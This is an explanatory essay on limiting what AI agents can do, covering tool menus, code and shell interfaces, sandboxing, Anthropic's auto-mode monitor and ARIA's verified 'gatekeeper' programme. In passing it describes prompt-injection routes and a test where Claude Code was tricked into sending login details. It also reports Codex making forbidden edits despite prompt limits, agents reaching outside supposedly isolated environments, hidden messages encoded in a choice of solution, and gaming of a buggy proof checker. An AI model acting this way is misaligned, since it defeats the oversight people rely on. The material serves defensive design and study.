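Zhao and colleagues propose narrowing the gap with *refinement types*, which restrict a value as well as its kind. A refund's type could allow only amounts up to the ticket price, and the compiler would reject a program unless it could show that the refund stays within this limit. Someone would have to write each rule, and many of the airline's rules depend on facts such as why a customer cancelled. The compiler could check that a program handles the stated reason as the rules require, but not whether the reason is true.

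## Coding agents: from fixed tools to open-ended code

TACIT's agents can use only functions that somebody has prepared in advance. Commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex instead give the model a *shell*, a program that runs any command a user could type, including programs the agent has just written. eBPF's developers also allowed more operations when users asked for them, but they added one operation or helper at a time, whereas a shell gives the agent access to everything installed on the machine at once.

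### One task, three interfaces

Suppose a company wants an agent to find last month's unpaid invoices and email them to the accounts department. If the agent has a fixed menu of actions, its developers might have written one called `email_unpaid_invoices(month)`, where the agent fills in only the month. The department's address is built into the action, so the agent can't choose another recipient. There are only twelve possible months, so a reviewer can test every plan before the agent is deployed. But the agent can't send only the invoices above €5,000 unless the menu has an action for that.

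An agent that combines approved functions in code could write this program:

```python
invoices = list_invoices(month="2026-09")
unpaid = [i for i in invoices if not i.paid]
send_email("accounts@example.com", format_table(unpaid))
```

The manager's new request requires one extra condition. The reviewer can read the whole plan before it runs and see that it sends one email, to accounts. But nobody can test every program an agent might write, and some effects depend on data the reviewer hasn't seen. A program that emails a reminder to each customer might send three messages or three thousand. If it takes the addresses from the invoices, whoever wrote an invoice chooses where its reminder is sent.

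With a shell, the agent might search a folder, extract text from PDF files, write a script that compares them with a bank statement, and send the result through the company's mail server. The agent usually chooses each command after seeing the output of the last one, so the reviewer has no complete plan to read and has to rely on the sandbox around the shell.

| Interface | What a reviewer can predict before the run | What stays open |
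|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | The action, the recipient and the kind of content | What the invoices contain |
| Code over approved functions | Which functions the program calls, and often with which inputs | Effects that depend on the data |
| Shell in a sandbox | Which files and servers the agent can reach | Everything the agent does within those limits |

### Agents that can't solve arbitrary tasks

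Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that developers should build agents that can't solve arbitrary tasks. Defences that rely on a language model to detect planted instructions will sometimes fail. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both agents and their defences depend on the current kind of model. They propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

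They describe six designs that follow this rule to different degrees. In the strictest, the *action-selector pattern*, the model translates a user's request into one of a fixed list of actions, and may fill in blanks in a template. Ordinary software carries out the action, and the model never receives the result. For example, a shop's chatbot could fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. Instructions hidden in an order can't influence the model, because it never receives the order's contents. In the invoice task, the model would receive the manager's request and the list of actions, but none of the invoices.

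A looser design, the *map-reduce pattern*, lets models read the files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with a similar task, in which a separate model examines each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it contains an invoice. Another part of the system collects the matching files and emails them. At worst, a malicious file is counted as an invoice and emailed, just as a real invoice would be. But no single model sees both an invoice and its proof of payment if they are in different files.

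The paper applies its designs to ten applications and describes what each would lose. Four of them show the range:

| Application | Restriction | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| File assistant | Only predefined commands | Most of the benefit of vague searches, such as "tax-related PDFs" |
| Customer service chatbot | Only requests similar to an approved list | Legitimate requests that nobody foresaw |
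| Database assistant | The model never reads query results | A judgement on whether the data answer the question |
| Coding agent | Outside code appears only as a formal list of functions | Explanations and examples from the documentation |

These are judgements about designs, not measurements, and some agents lose more usefulness than others. An email assistant that fixes its list of actions before reading any messages would lose little, since a stranger's email shouldn't decide what the assistant does next. A planted instruction could still change the text of an email the assistant was already going to send. Programmers spend much of the day reading unfamiliar documentation and reacting to error messages, so a coding agent that can't do either freely loses much of its usefulness.

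### The same tools in a better notation

Agents with a fixed set of tools usually make one structured request at a time in JSON, a text format for data. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do better when they write Python instead, an approach they call CodeAct. They gave 17 models the same tools in both formats.

On tasks that took a single call, most models did about as well or better with code, but the notation made little difference. GPT-4 Turbo did worse, getting 76.7 per cent of calls right in Python and 82.7 per cent in JSON. On 82 harder tasks that usually took several calls to several tools, it solved 74.4 per cent with Python, 53.7 per cent with plain-text commands and 52.4 per cent with JSON. With Python, it also needed about two fewer turns per task. A program can store a result, pass it to another tool and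 repeat the process for every item on a list, while a JSON agent has to make each call separately.

These gains come mainly from the notation, because the tools were the same. But the code agents could also use Python to sort a list or add up figures without a tool.

By November 2025, the main commercial argument for code was cost. An agent may have access to thousands of tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* explains that agents normally load every tool's description before they start and pass every intermediate result through the model. If an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive to a sales database this way, the model processes the transcript twice, which could add 50,000 tokens (the units of text that models read and write). An agent that writes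 code can load only the descriptions it needs, and its program can copy the transcript directly. In Anthropic's worked example, this reduces the total from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. The article gives no success rates, and it acknowledges that running an agent's code requires a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid.

In a controlled comparison, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same functions as JSON calls and as Python. Eleven models did at least as well with Python, but the average score was slightly lower with Python (77.0 per cent) than with JSON (78.6). Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, caused the drop by writing line breaks incorrectly, which crashed their programs. Without them, the average was 82.3 per cent with Python and 78.0 with JSON. Python's advantage was largest on long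 chains of calls, at 18.8 percentage points for chains of 12 or more. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out JSON calls when a task required more than about 70 at once, whereas a Python loop made all 100. The functions only returned their own inputs, so the test measured whether a model wrote the right calls, not whether it could finish a real task.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested agents on complete tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools for billing, documents, calendars and similar work. The scoring program checked the state of the simulated company, not what the agent claimed to have done. Agents used 70 to 90 per cent fewer tokens when they wrote code than when they made ordinary tool calls.

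| Agent | Ordinary calls | Code | Code, without notes on what tools return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Gemma's gain of 2.5 points could be chance, but the other two gains are statistically significant. The last column shows that without notes on the form of each tool's results, two of the three agents did worse with code than with ordinary calls. An agent that makes ordinary calls sees each result before deciding what to do next, but one that writes code has to handle results it hasn't seen yet. The comparison also changed how agents found their tools, so the switch to code doesn't account for the whole difference.

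*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness. Across ten sets of real tools, code used fewer tokens, less time and fewer turns than step-by-step calls, with work of similar quality. But step-by-step calls did better on tasks where the agent has to adapt, such as deciding which search results are relevant, and some programs failed because they lacked a branch for a case that came up. Writing a program commits the agent to a plan. This can make it harder for the agent to adapt, but it lets a reviewer read the plan in advance, which isn't possible when the agent adapts at every step.

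### What a shell adds

A company could get these gains without a shell by letting an agent combine approved functions in code, provided that something prevents the code from doing anything else. The comparisons didn't test such a barrier. Patel and colleagues ran the agents' Python in an ordinary shell process. Rai limited the resources a program could use but did not isolate it in a container. Ordinary Python can open files and start other programs, so telling an agent which functions are approved doesn't stop its code from calling others. TACIT's language rules are one way to block such calls.

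Requiring an agent to act through JSON tool calls doesn't guarantee a narrow set of actions either. If one of the tools runs any shell command it is given, the agent can do anything the shell can.

The evidence for giving coding agents wider powers comes more from experience than from experiments. Wang and colleagues show an agent using existing Python packages to download data, train a statistical model and draw charts without anyone having to write a tool, but this example doesn't measure how many more tasks agents complete. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, reports that he no longer uses MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and software libraries achieve the same goals more effectively. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) says that coding agents are of limited use without access to files, a shell and the network.

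*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Patel et al., 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with their full sets of tools, with only a shell, and with only a way to run code. It reported that limiting the agents to running code changed the share of tasks they solved by less than three percentage points. This limit removed hardly any of the agents' abilities, though, because arbitrary code can edit files, search them and start other programs.

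The experiment also shows that telling an agent not to use a tool doesn't prevent it from doing so. Only the prompt set the limits, so Codex could ignore them. It made 344 edits with its own editing tool when that tool was allowed, 7 when its instructions permitted only the shell, and 4 when they permitted only code. Codex mostly complied, but a reviewer who assumed that the forbidden tool was unavailable would have been wrong about those last 11 edits.

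### A claim about reach

Because a shell can run such a wide range of commands, Claude Code originally asked the user before it changed a file or ran most commands. The user, as reviewer, had to predict the effect of each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands may have been harmless, but Anthropic also found that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

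Sandboxing asks a different question. Instead of predicting what a particular command will do, the reviewer relies on one claim about every possible program:

Whatever the program does, it reads only files in R, changes only files in W and connects only to servers in H.

In Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), W is the project folder and H is a list of approved servers. The operating system enforces the file limits, and all network traffic must go through a separate program that checks its destination. These limits also cover any program that the agent's program starts. The file and network limits are both necessary because an agent with unlimited network access could send out passwords it finds, and one that can change any file could alter the system and remove the network limits.

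This bound is also one-sided, and it can be very loose. Suppose R contains 400 invoices and 20 employment contracts, and H contains the company's mail server. A reviewer who approves the invoice task has to accept that any of the 420 files might go to anyone with an email address. The company could keep the contracts out of R, make the invoices read-only and replace the mail server with one that delivers only to the accounts department. At worst, the accounts department would then receive the wrong invoices. But somebody would have to design these limits for this task, which is much like writing a menu. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because every new capability needs its own configuration.

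Within Anthropic, sandboxing cut approval requests by 84 per cent. This figure does not measure prevented harm, but fewer interruptions may help people judge the remaining requests more carefully.

For actions outside the sandbox, Anthropic has partly replaced the human reviewer with a model. In *auto mode*, this model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls and let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few of these actions, the true share let through could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic says that auto mode is better than no checks and probably worse than careful approval by hand.

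Auto mode also slightly narrows the agent's vocabulary of actions. Some users had set Claude Code to run every Python program or every shell command without asking. Auto mode ignores these rules because either one permits almost anything, but it keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

A limit on reach also works when the agent's instructions come from the user. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code plausible instructions that included sending login details to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that checking the user's intentions can't help here, because the user did give the instructions, whereas a sandbox can keep the login details out of R and the outside address out of H.

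### How the permitted interfaces changed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems from environments their developers believed were isolated. Anthropic had already reported changes to the interfaces of its products in May, some of them in response to earlier leaks:

- **Network access.** Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, may contact Anthropic's own servers, which it needs in order to run. That permission also allowed uploads to other customers' accounts, and outsiders showed that an attacker could receive a user's files this way. Cowork now lets a request through only if it carries the identity of the current session.
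- **Project settings.** Claude Code used to read a project's settings, which can contain commands, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. It now waits for the answer.
- **Folders.** Cowork offers three kinds of access to a folder: reading only, reading and writing, and reading and writing without deletion.

In the first case, the sandbox worked as specified, since the files went only to a server in H. The files leaked because the specification treated the server as a single place, although it offered many functions. Anthropic now recommends thinking of an approved server as a "capability grant" that includes everything the server can do. This fix partly returns to reviewing actions, because a program now has to inspect each request as well as its destination.

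The sandbox's trusted base includes the software that isolates programs, the network filter and the settings. Anthropic reports that the widely used isolation software has been dependable and that the part that failed was a filter it had written itself. Customers often can't judge parts that a company writes itself. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, praises Anthropic's account but complains that companies rarely document their sandboxes well enough for him to know how far to trust them.

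### Who pays for a narrow vocabulary

Anthropic openly makes a commercial argument for giving agents wide access. A year earlier, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but such access is now routine. It argues that as agents take over work that used to need a person or a whole team, the benefits of using them eventually outweigh the risk, as long as developers can limit the damage.

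However, the costs of a narrow menu and the risks of a wide interface fall on partly different people. When a menu lacks an action, the customer notices immediately and may switch to a competitor, and the vendor has to pay engineers to add it. Harm from a wide interface is rarer, and part of it falls on people who never chose the product, such as the employees whose contracts were in the invoice folder. A vendor that considers only its own losses will therefore choose a wider interface than one that considers everyone's. It's hard to tell how much interfaces widened because of this pressure and how much because users needed more. Vendors do sometimes accept the cost of restriction, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it judged the potential damage from Claude Mythos Preview too high for release.

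Competition can also favor some restrictions. A sandbox that removes most approval requests makes a product more pleasant to use, so vendors have a commercial reason to build one. They have no such reason to add a limit that stops the agent from completing tasks. Vendors will therefore probably invest in limiting what an agent can reach sooner than in precisely modeling what each action does, even where the task is regular enough for a fixed menu of actions.

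Narrow action vocabularies persist where people repeatedly want the same few things. Patel and colleagues say that JSON calls remain the dominant interface in deployed agents, but they give only one example, and JSON calls can allow as wide a range of actions as a shell. A furniture shop's chatbot mostly needs to answer questions, file returns and cancel orders, so its owner loses little by limiting it to these actions. Regulation can also keep vocabularies narrow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a chatbot for medicine leaflets that may not legally go beyond what the leaflet says, and one of their designs displays only the relevant passages.

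The user's expertise matters too. On its chat website, Anthropic runs Claude's code in a temporary container with no access to the user's computer. Claude Code gets more access because its users are mostly developers, who can read a shell command and decide whether to allow an exception. Cowork's users often can't, so Anthropic doesn't ask them to approve individual commands. Instead, it runs the agent's code in a separate virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has chosen.

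## Safeguarded AI: a gatekeeper for plans, and the turn to verified software

A sandbox limits what a coding agent can reach but doesn't help predict what the agent will do there. David Dalrymple would require more: an AI system should control nothing important until someone has proved a limit on the harm it can do. In his open agency architecture of December 2022, people and AI systems would first write a purely descriptive model of the world. A powerful AI would then search for a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in every situation, and a program would check the policy's effects in the model against a formal specification. Like Drexler's open agency, this design separates planning from approval, but it also requires a proof.

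The design was meant to protect humanity from dangerous AI until people had learned to build AI they could trust. It depended on several hypotheses. One was that people could build and understand a model accurate enough for this task, and such a model would have had to cover a great deal. Another was that they could write down conditions that would make a catastrophe unlikely, without formalising everything people value.

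In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues turned the idea into a family of methods for tasks of any size. An AI system counts as *guaranteed safe* if a *verifier* gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies a *safety specification* relative to a *world model*. The world model is the reviewer's model, and the definition requires it to cover, or overestimate, every future effect that matters to the specification.

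The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, backed this approach with £59 million. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the programme's plan to build a "gatekeeper" for one domain at a time. Dalrymple hoped that rival developers would all agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if this yielded more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI and made the world safe within 15 years.

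### From a world model to a running controller

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for a team to build the machine-learning parts, describes most of the workflow:

1. Experts in one domain, such as electricity supply, write a mathematical model of it with the help of AI assistants, and people audit the model.
2. They write a safety specification. It might limit the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
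3. A more powerful AI, which ARIA considers unsafe to deploy directly, works in isolation. It produces a controller for the task and a *proof certificate*, which shows that the controller meets the specification in the model.
4. A small program checks the certificate. If the limit on the probability of harm is above an agreed threshold, the gatekeeper rejects the controller.
5. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares measurements with the model. If they disagree, a backup controller takes over, which performs less well but has a guarantee that holds in more situations.

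The certificate lets people use an AI they don't trust. Someone who claims that 8,051 isn't prime can supply the factors 83 and 97, and anyone can multiply them to check the claim without knowing how they were found. Similarly, the function that defines a robot's funnel is hard to find but easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. The trusted base is still much larger, because it also includes the world model and the specification.

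ARIA wanted the certificate to show that the solution is unique as well as correct. One likely reason is that an AI could otherwise send a message through its choice among correct solutions. If a thousand controllers satisfy the specification, the AI can encode about ten bits in its choice of which to submit, and checking for correctness would not reveal the message. Requiring uniqueness would close this side channel, but the specification must then also define which safe controller is best.

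*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees, with improvised tests at level 1, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read at level 10. It says strong guarantees need at least level 8. ARIA's programme would also have considered level 7, where the estimated probability of failure is certain to become correct only with unlimited computing time. With limited time, the estimate may be too low, and a planner that searches for plans with low estimates will tend to find ones whose risk is underestimated.

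### A battery that must keep a reserve

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for projects in physical domains, suggested applications including electricity balancing, which means matching supply to demand at every moment. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) reports that Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year on balancing. Operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep backup power stations running and waste some renewable energy. Dalrymple thinks AI could make better decisions about when to charge and discharge batteries. His sample specifications include a minimum voltage and a minimum number of minutes of backup power.

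In an invented example, a controller runs a town's battery. Every quarter of an hour, it may choose a planned rate of charge or discharge of up to 40 megawatts (MW), and it can do nothing else. The specification says that the battery must always hold 30 minutes of emergency power at 40 MW, which is 20 megawatt-hours (MWh). The model is one equation:

E′ = E − (d + w)/4.

E is the energy in the battery now and E′ is the energy 15 minutes later, both in MWh. The planned discharge d is negative when the battery charges. The shortfall in wind power, which the battery has to make up, is w. The model assumes that w is never more than 20 MW.

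Suppose the battery holds 32 MWh.

| Planned discharge | Energy left if the wind forecast is right | Energy left if wind is 20 MW short | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | 22 MWh | 17 MWh | Refuse |
| 28 MW | 25 MWh | 20 MWh | Accept |
| None | 32 MWh | 27 MWh | Accept |

The gatekeeper doesn't have to check each decision if the AI can prove that its controller always obeys the rule

d ≤ 4(E − 20) − 20.

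Since w is at most 20, d + w is then at most 4(E − 20), so E′ is at least E − (E − 20) = 20. A battery that starts with at least 20 MWh therefore still has at least that much a quarter of an hour later, and the same argument covers every later step. The controller can use any method to choose d within the rule, including a neural network that nobody understands. The rule limits the battery even when the wind forecast turns out to be right, as it usually does. If the town needs 40 MW from the battery and the rule permits 28, a power station has to supply the other 12.

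The proof leaves out several effects:

- The wind shortfall may exceed 20 MW. Dalrymple's example of a combination that tests might miss is a transformer that overheats in a heatwave while clouds reduce renewable output.
- An ageing battery may hold less energy than its meter shows.
- The equation tracks energy but not voltage or the frequency of the current. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, Dalrymple reported that grid experts suspected a problem with synchronisation, although the authorities were still investigating.
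- Other batteries may follow the same rule. At 20 MWh, the rule requires a battery to plan to charge at 20 MW or more. If 50 batteries reach that level during the same calm evening, they plan to draw 1,000 MW from the grid when it can least spare the power.

The safety rule itself causes the last effect, a leak through permitted actions. Each of the 50 batteries has a valid certificate, but no certificate covers all of them together.

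### The monitor and the backup controller

A monitor can catch some of these failures by checking whether the model's assumptions still hold. In the battery example, it would measure the wind shortfall and switch to the backup controller when the shortfall exceeds 20 MW. The backup controller might stop all planned discharge and start a gas turbine.

The proof has to allow for the time the handover takes, because a controller, a monitor and a backup that are each sound may still fail as a system. Suppose the shortfall jumps to 50 MW when the battery holds exactly 20 MWh. The controller plans to charge at 20 MW, so the battery loses energy at 30 MW. If the turbine needs six minutes to take over, the battery loses 3 MWh and has 17 left, which is about 25 minutes of emergency power instead of 30. To guarantee the full 30 minutes, the controller would need to keep 23 MWh in reserve, and someone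 would have to show that the shortfall can't jump by more than in this example.

The backup needs its own model. In an example about self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup system a smaller specification and a model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The car might abandon its destination and only try to stop without hitting anyone. This works if a safe fallback exists. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and a grid operator who disconnects a town to protect the network harms the people who lose power.

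The monitor also can't detect what it doesn't measure. If it reads the same faulty meter as the controller, it will get the same reading of 32 MWh for the battery.

### Does the proof apply to the real grid?

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof about a model can't show that the model fits the physical world. The algebra above proves that E′ stays at or above 20 in the equation, but only measurement can show whether the equation describes a particular battery. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physical laws wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe.

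They offer several replies. One is to include the model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a proven policy satisfies the specification over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the battery model fails in at most one quarter-hour in a million. A year has 35,040 quarter-hours, so the guarantee holds for the whole year with a probability of about 96.6 per cent. Dalrymple compares his approach with nuclear safety, where standards often require less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. To meet that standard, the model could fail in no more than about one quarter-hour in 350 million, or once in 10,000 years. No weather record is long enough to confirm such a figure, so it would have to come from another model with its own assumptions. The bound ε also has to hold under the policy that the AI chose,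 which may exploit model errors that rarely matter under today's human operators.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models must be possible in a world with such an AI. This argument is weak because a dangerous AI's model only has to be right about the one plan it carries out, while a reviewer's model has to be right about every plan the vocabulary allows. People may also be unable to read the AI's model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against clarity.

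Their broadest reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and explicit assumptions can be audited by people and checked by a monitor. But they can still be false, and people may trust a precise number derived from them more than they should.

The most useful reply is to restrict the domain and the actions so that there is less to model. In its 2024 call, ARIA asked for domains that scientists already understand, that don't depend too sensitively on their starting conditions, and whose difficulty comes mainly from having many parts. Where people are involved, the model can include a range of things they might do, and the proof must hold for all of them. A wider range makes the guarantee more reliable but leaves fewer acceptable plans.

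This reply answers about half of the objection. A controller that can only charge and discharge a battery can't exploit the model's errors about share prices or human psychology. But restricting the controller doesn't restrict the wind, the other batteries or the people nearby. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers who get used to self-driving cars may become more aggressive around them, which would invalidate an earlier safety assessment even if the cars' software never changed. The reply therefore works better for disturbances with known physical limits than for those caused by people who adapt to the system.

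### What ARIA changed

ARIA planned to test these ideas in practice, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams would work on applications. One Oxford project was about coordinating many small devices on the grid, where, according to the university, a lack of safety guarantees keeps operators from adopting learned controllers. ARIA intended to fund two to four domains in a second phase and hoped that an operator would be using one of the systems by 2028. It also planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine-learning work.

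ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills without special funding, and thought he probably would not have selected any team. ARIA later dropped the second phase of physical applications too.

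Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director and published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann confirms that the £18 million went to tooling, the languages, databases and checkers that AI agents and people would use to write and verify proofs. Application work now starts with cybersecurity. She also writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely", so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead.

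| Change | ARIA's stated reason | What the reason concerns |
|---|---|---|
| £18 million moved from machine learning to tooling | General-purpose models will probably learn the skills anyway | Feasibility of finding proofs |
| Second phase of physical applications dropped | Developers have made powerful AI openly available, and cybersecurity is more urgent | Adoption and urgency |
| Less reliance on agreement about gatekeepers | Timely consensus has become less likely | Adoption |

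The reason in the second row comes from ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat interface. This made most sense if developers might keep high-risk models off the open market, a hypothesis ARIA considers refuted.

None of these reasons is a failed attempt to model a power grid. The first, an expectation that AI will get better at finding proofs, even favors the approach. But better proof search doesn't make a world model more accurate, and ARIA has cancelled the phase that would have tested its models in use. A funder also has little incentive to dwell on technical disappointments when it explains a change of course, so their absence from these documents is weak evidence that there were none. It is still unknown whether a gatekeeper can work for a physical system of realistic size. Ammann still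 lists controllers with monitors and backups as a later aim.

### Software as the easier domain

In 2024, ARIA called verified software "highly suitable" for a simplified gatekeeper but left it out because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. Two years later, it became the programme's first priority. ARIA's web page lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and the containment of AI agents.

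Software is easier to model because people wrote most of what the model has to describe. The rules of a programming language define what each instruction does, so a proof can cover every possible input without predicting physical conditions such as the weather. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for the cybersecurity projects, argues that an attacker wins by finding an input that makes a program do something its designers didn't intend. A proof that no such input exists would rule out this kind of attack. An earlier US military programme, HACMS, gives this argument some practical support. Its verified components, including the seL4 microkernel (a small operating-system core), withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter.

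The claim covers only attacks that send data to a running program. ARIA excludes deception of staff, wrong settings, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. It estimates that the covered attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent the other 60 to 70 per cent.

Writing such proofs by hand takes a great deal of labor. According to ARIA, the operating-system core seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than seven lines per person per week. Ammann cites an estimate that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks to rewrite a 16,000-line biology toolkit without proofs, which is more than 900 lines a week even at the slowest pace. An operating-system core is harder to write than a toolkit, so proof accounts for only part of the difference, but the labor it requires explains why few companies have verified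 their software.

AI systems can now do some of this work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs, a task known as *vericoding*. ARIA reports these success rates:

| Language | Specifications met with a verified program |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 44% |
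| Lean | 27% |

Dafny leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs more explicit steps, which probably explains part of the gap. The rates are for models from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. But the test supplied the specifications, which in practice someone has to write. Success on separate tasks also doesn't show that a model can verify a large system whose parts depend on one another.

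ARIA's budget gives a rough idea of what AI-assisted proof costs in 2026. ARIA expected each team to have two to four people and £2.5 to £3.5 million for 10 to 15 months, and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle, or up to about £1.6 million over 15 months. Proof is therefore still not cheap, although a team might verify far more code for this money than people could by hand.

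A proof-writing AI can also work with a very small set of actions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training one that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add proven facts to a library. The proof checker would test each addition.

### How a verified program can still be wrong

The most common problem is probably a specification that asks for too little. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in order. This Lean program meets the specification:

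```lean
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  simp [mySort]
```

The program discards the list and returns an empty one. An empty list counts as sorted, so the proof is valid. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A person would notice this omission here, but could miss one in the specification of a network firewall, which may run to many pages. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and the programme funds tools that help people audit them, for example by showing surprising cases that a specification permits.

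A proof can also depend on an unproved assumption. In Lean, the line `axiom shortcut : False` assumes a contradiction, from which every statement follows. The checker accepts later proofs that use it, because each step is valid given the assumption. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so a reviewer who reads the list can easily catch this trick. An axiom such as "the disk always returns the data written to it" is harder to judge, because it sounds reasonable and is usually true.

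Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, since a program has to be correct in all cases, not just the tested ones. That is right as long as the checker works. If it has a bug, an AI that makes millions of attempts may find a false proof that the checker accepts, and training would then reward the AI for using that proof. A small checker reduces this risk, and ARIA's call includes verifying proof tools among its targets.

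The proof may also be about something other than the program that runs. A customer who receives a program and a certificate needs evidence that the certificate applies to that program. A compiler can introduce errors when it translates correct source code, which is why researchers built CompCert, a verified compiler that took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Processor manuals describe instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, which two manufacturers may interpret differently. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

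ARIA therefore pays for attacks as well as proofs. In each eight-week cycle, teams have six weeks to build and verify a component. An independent team that has seen all of their work then spends a week trying to break it, and the builders use the last week to study the results and choose the next target. A successful attack would show which part of the specification, the assumptions or the trusted base was wrong, but a failed one would be less informative because real attackers have much longer than a week.
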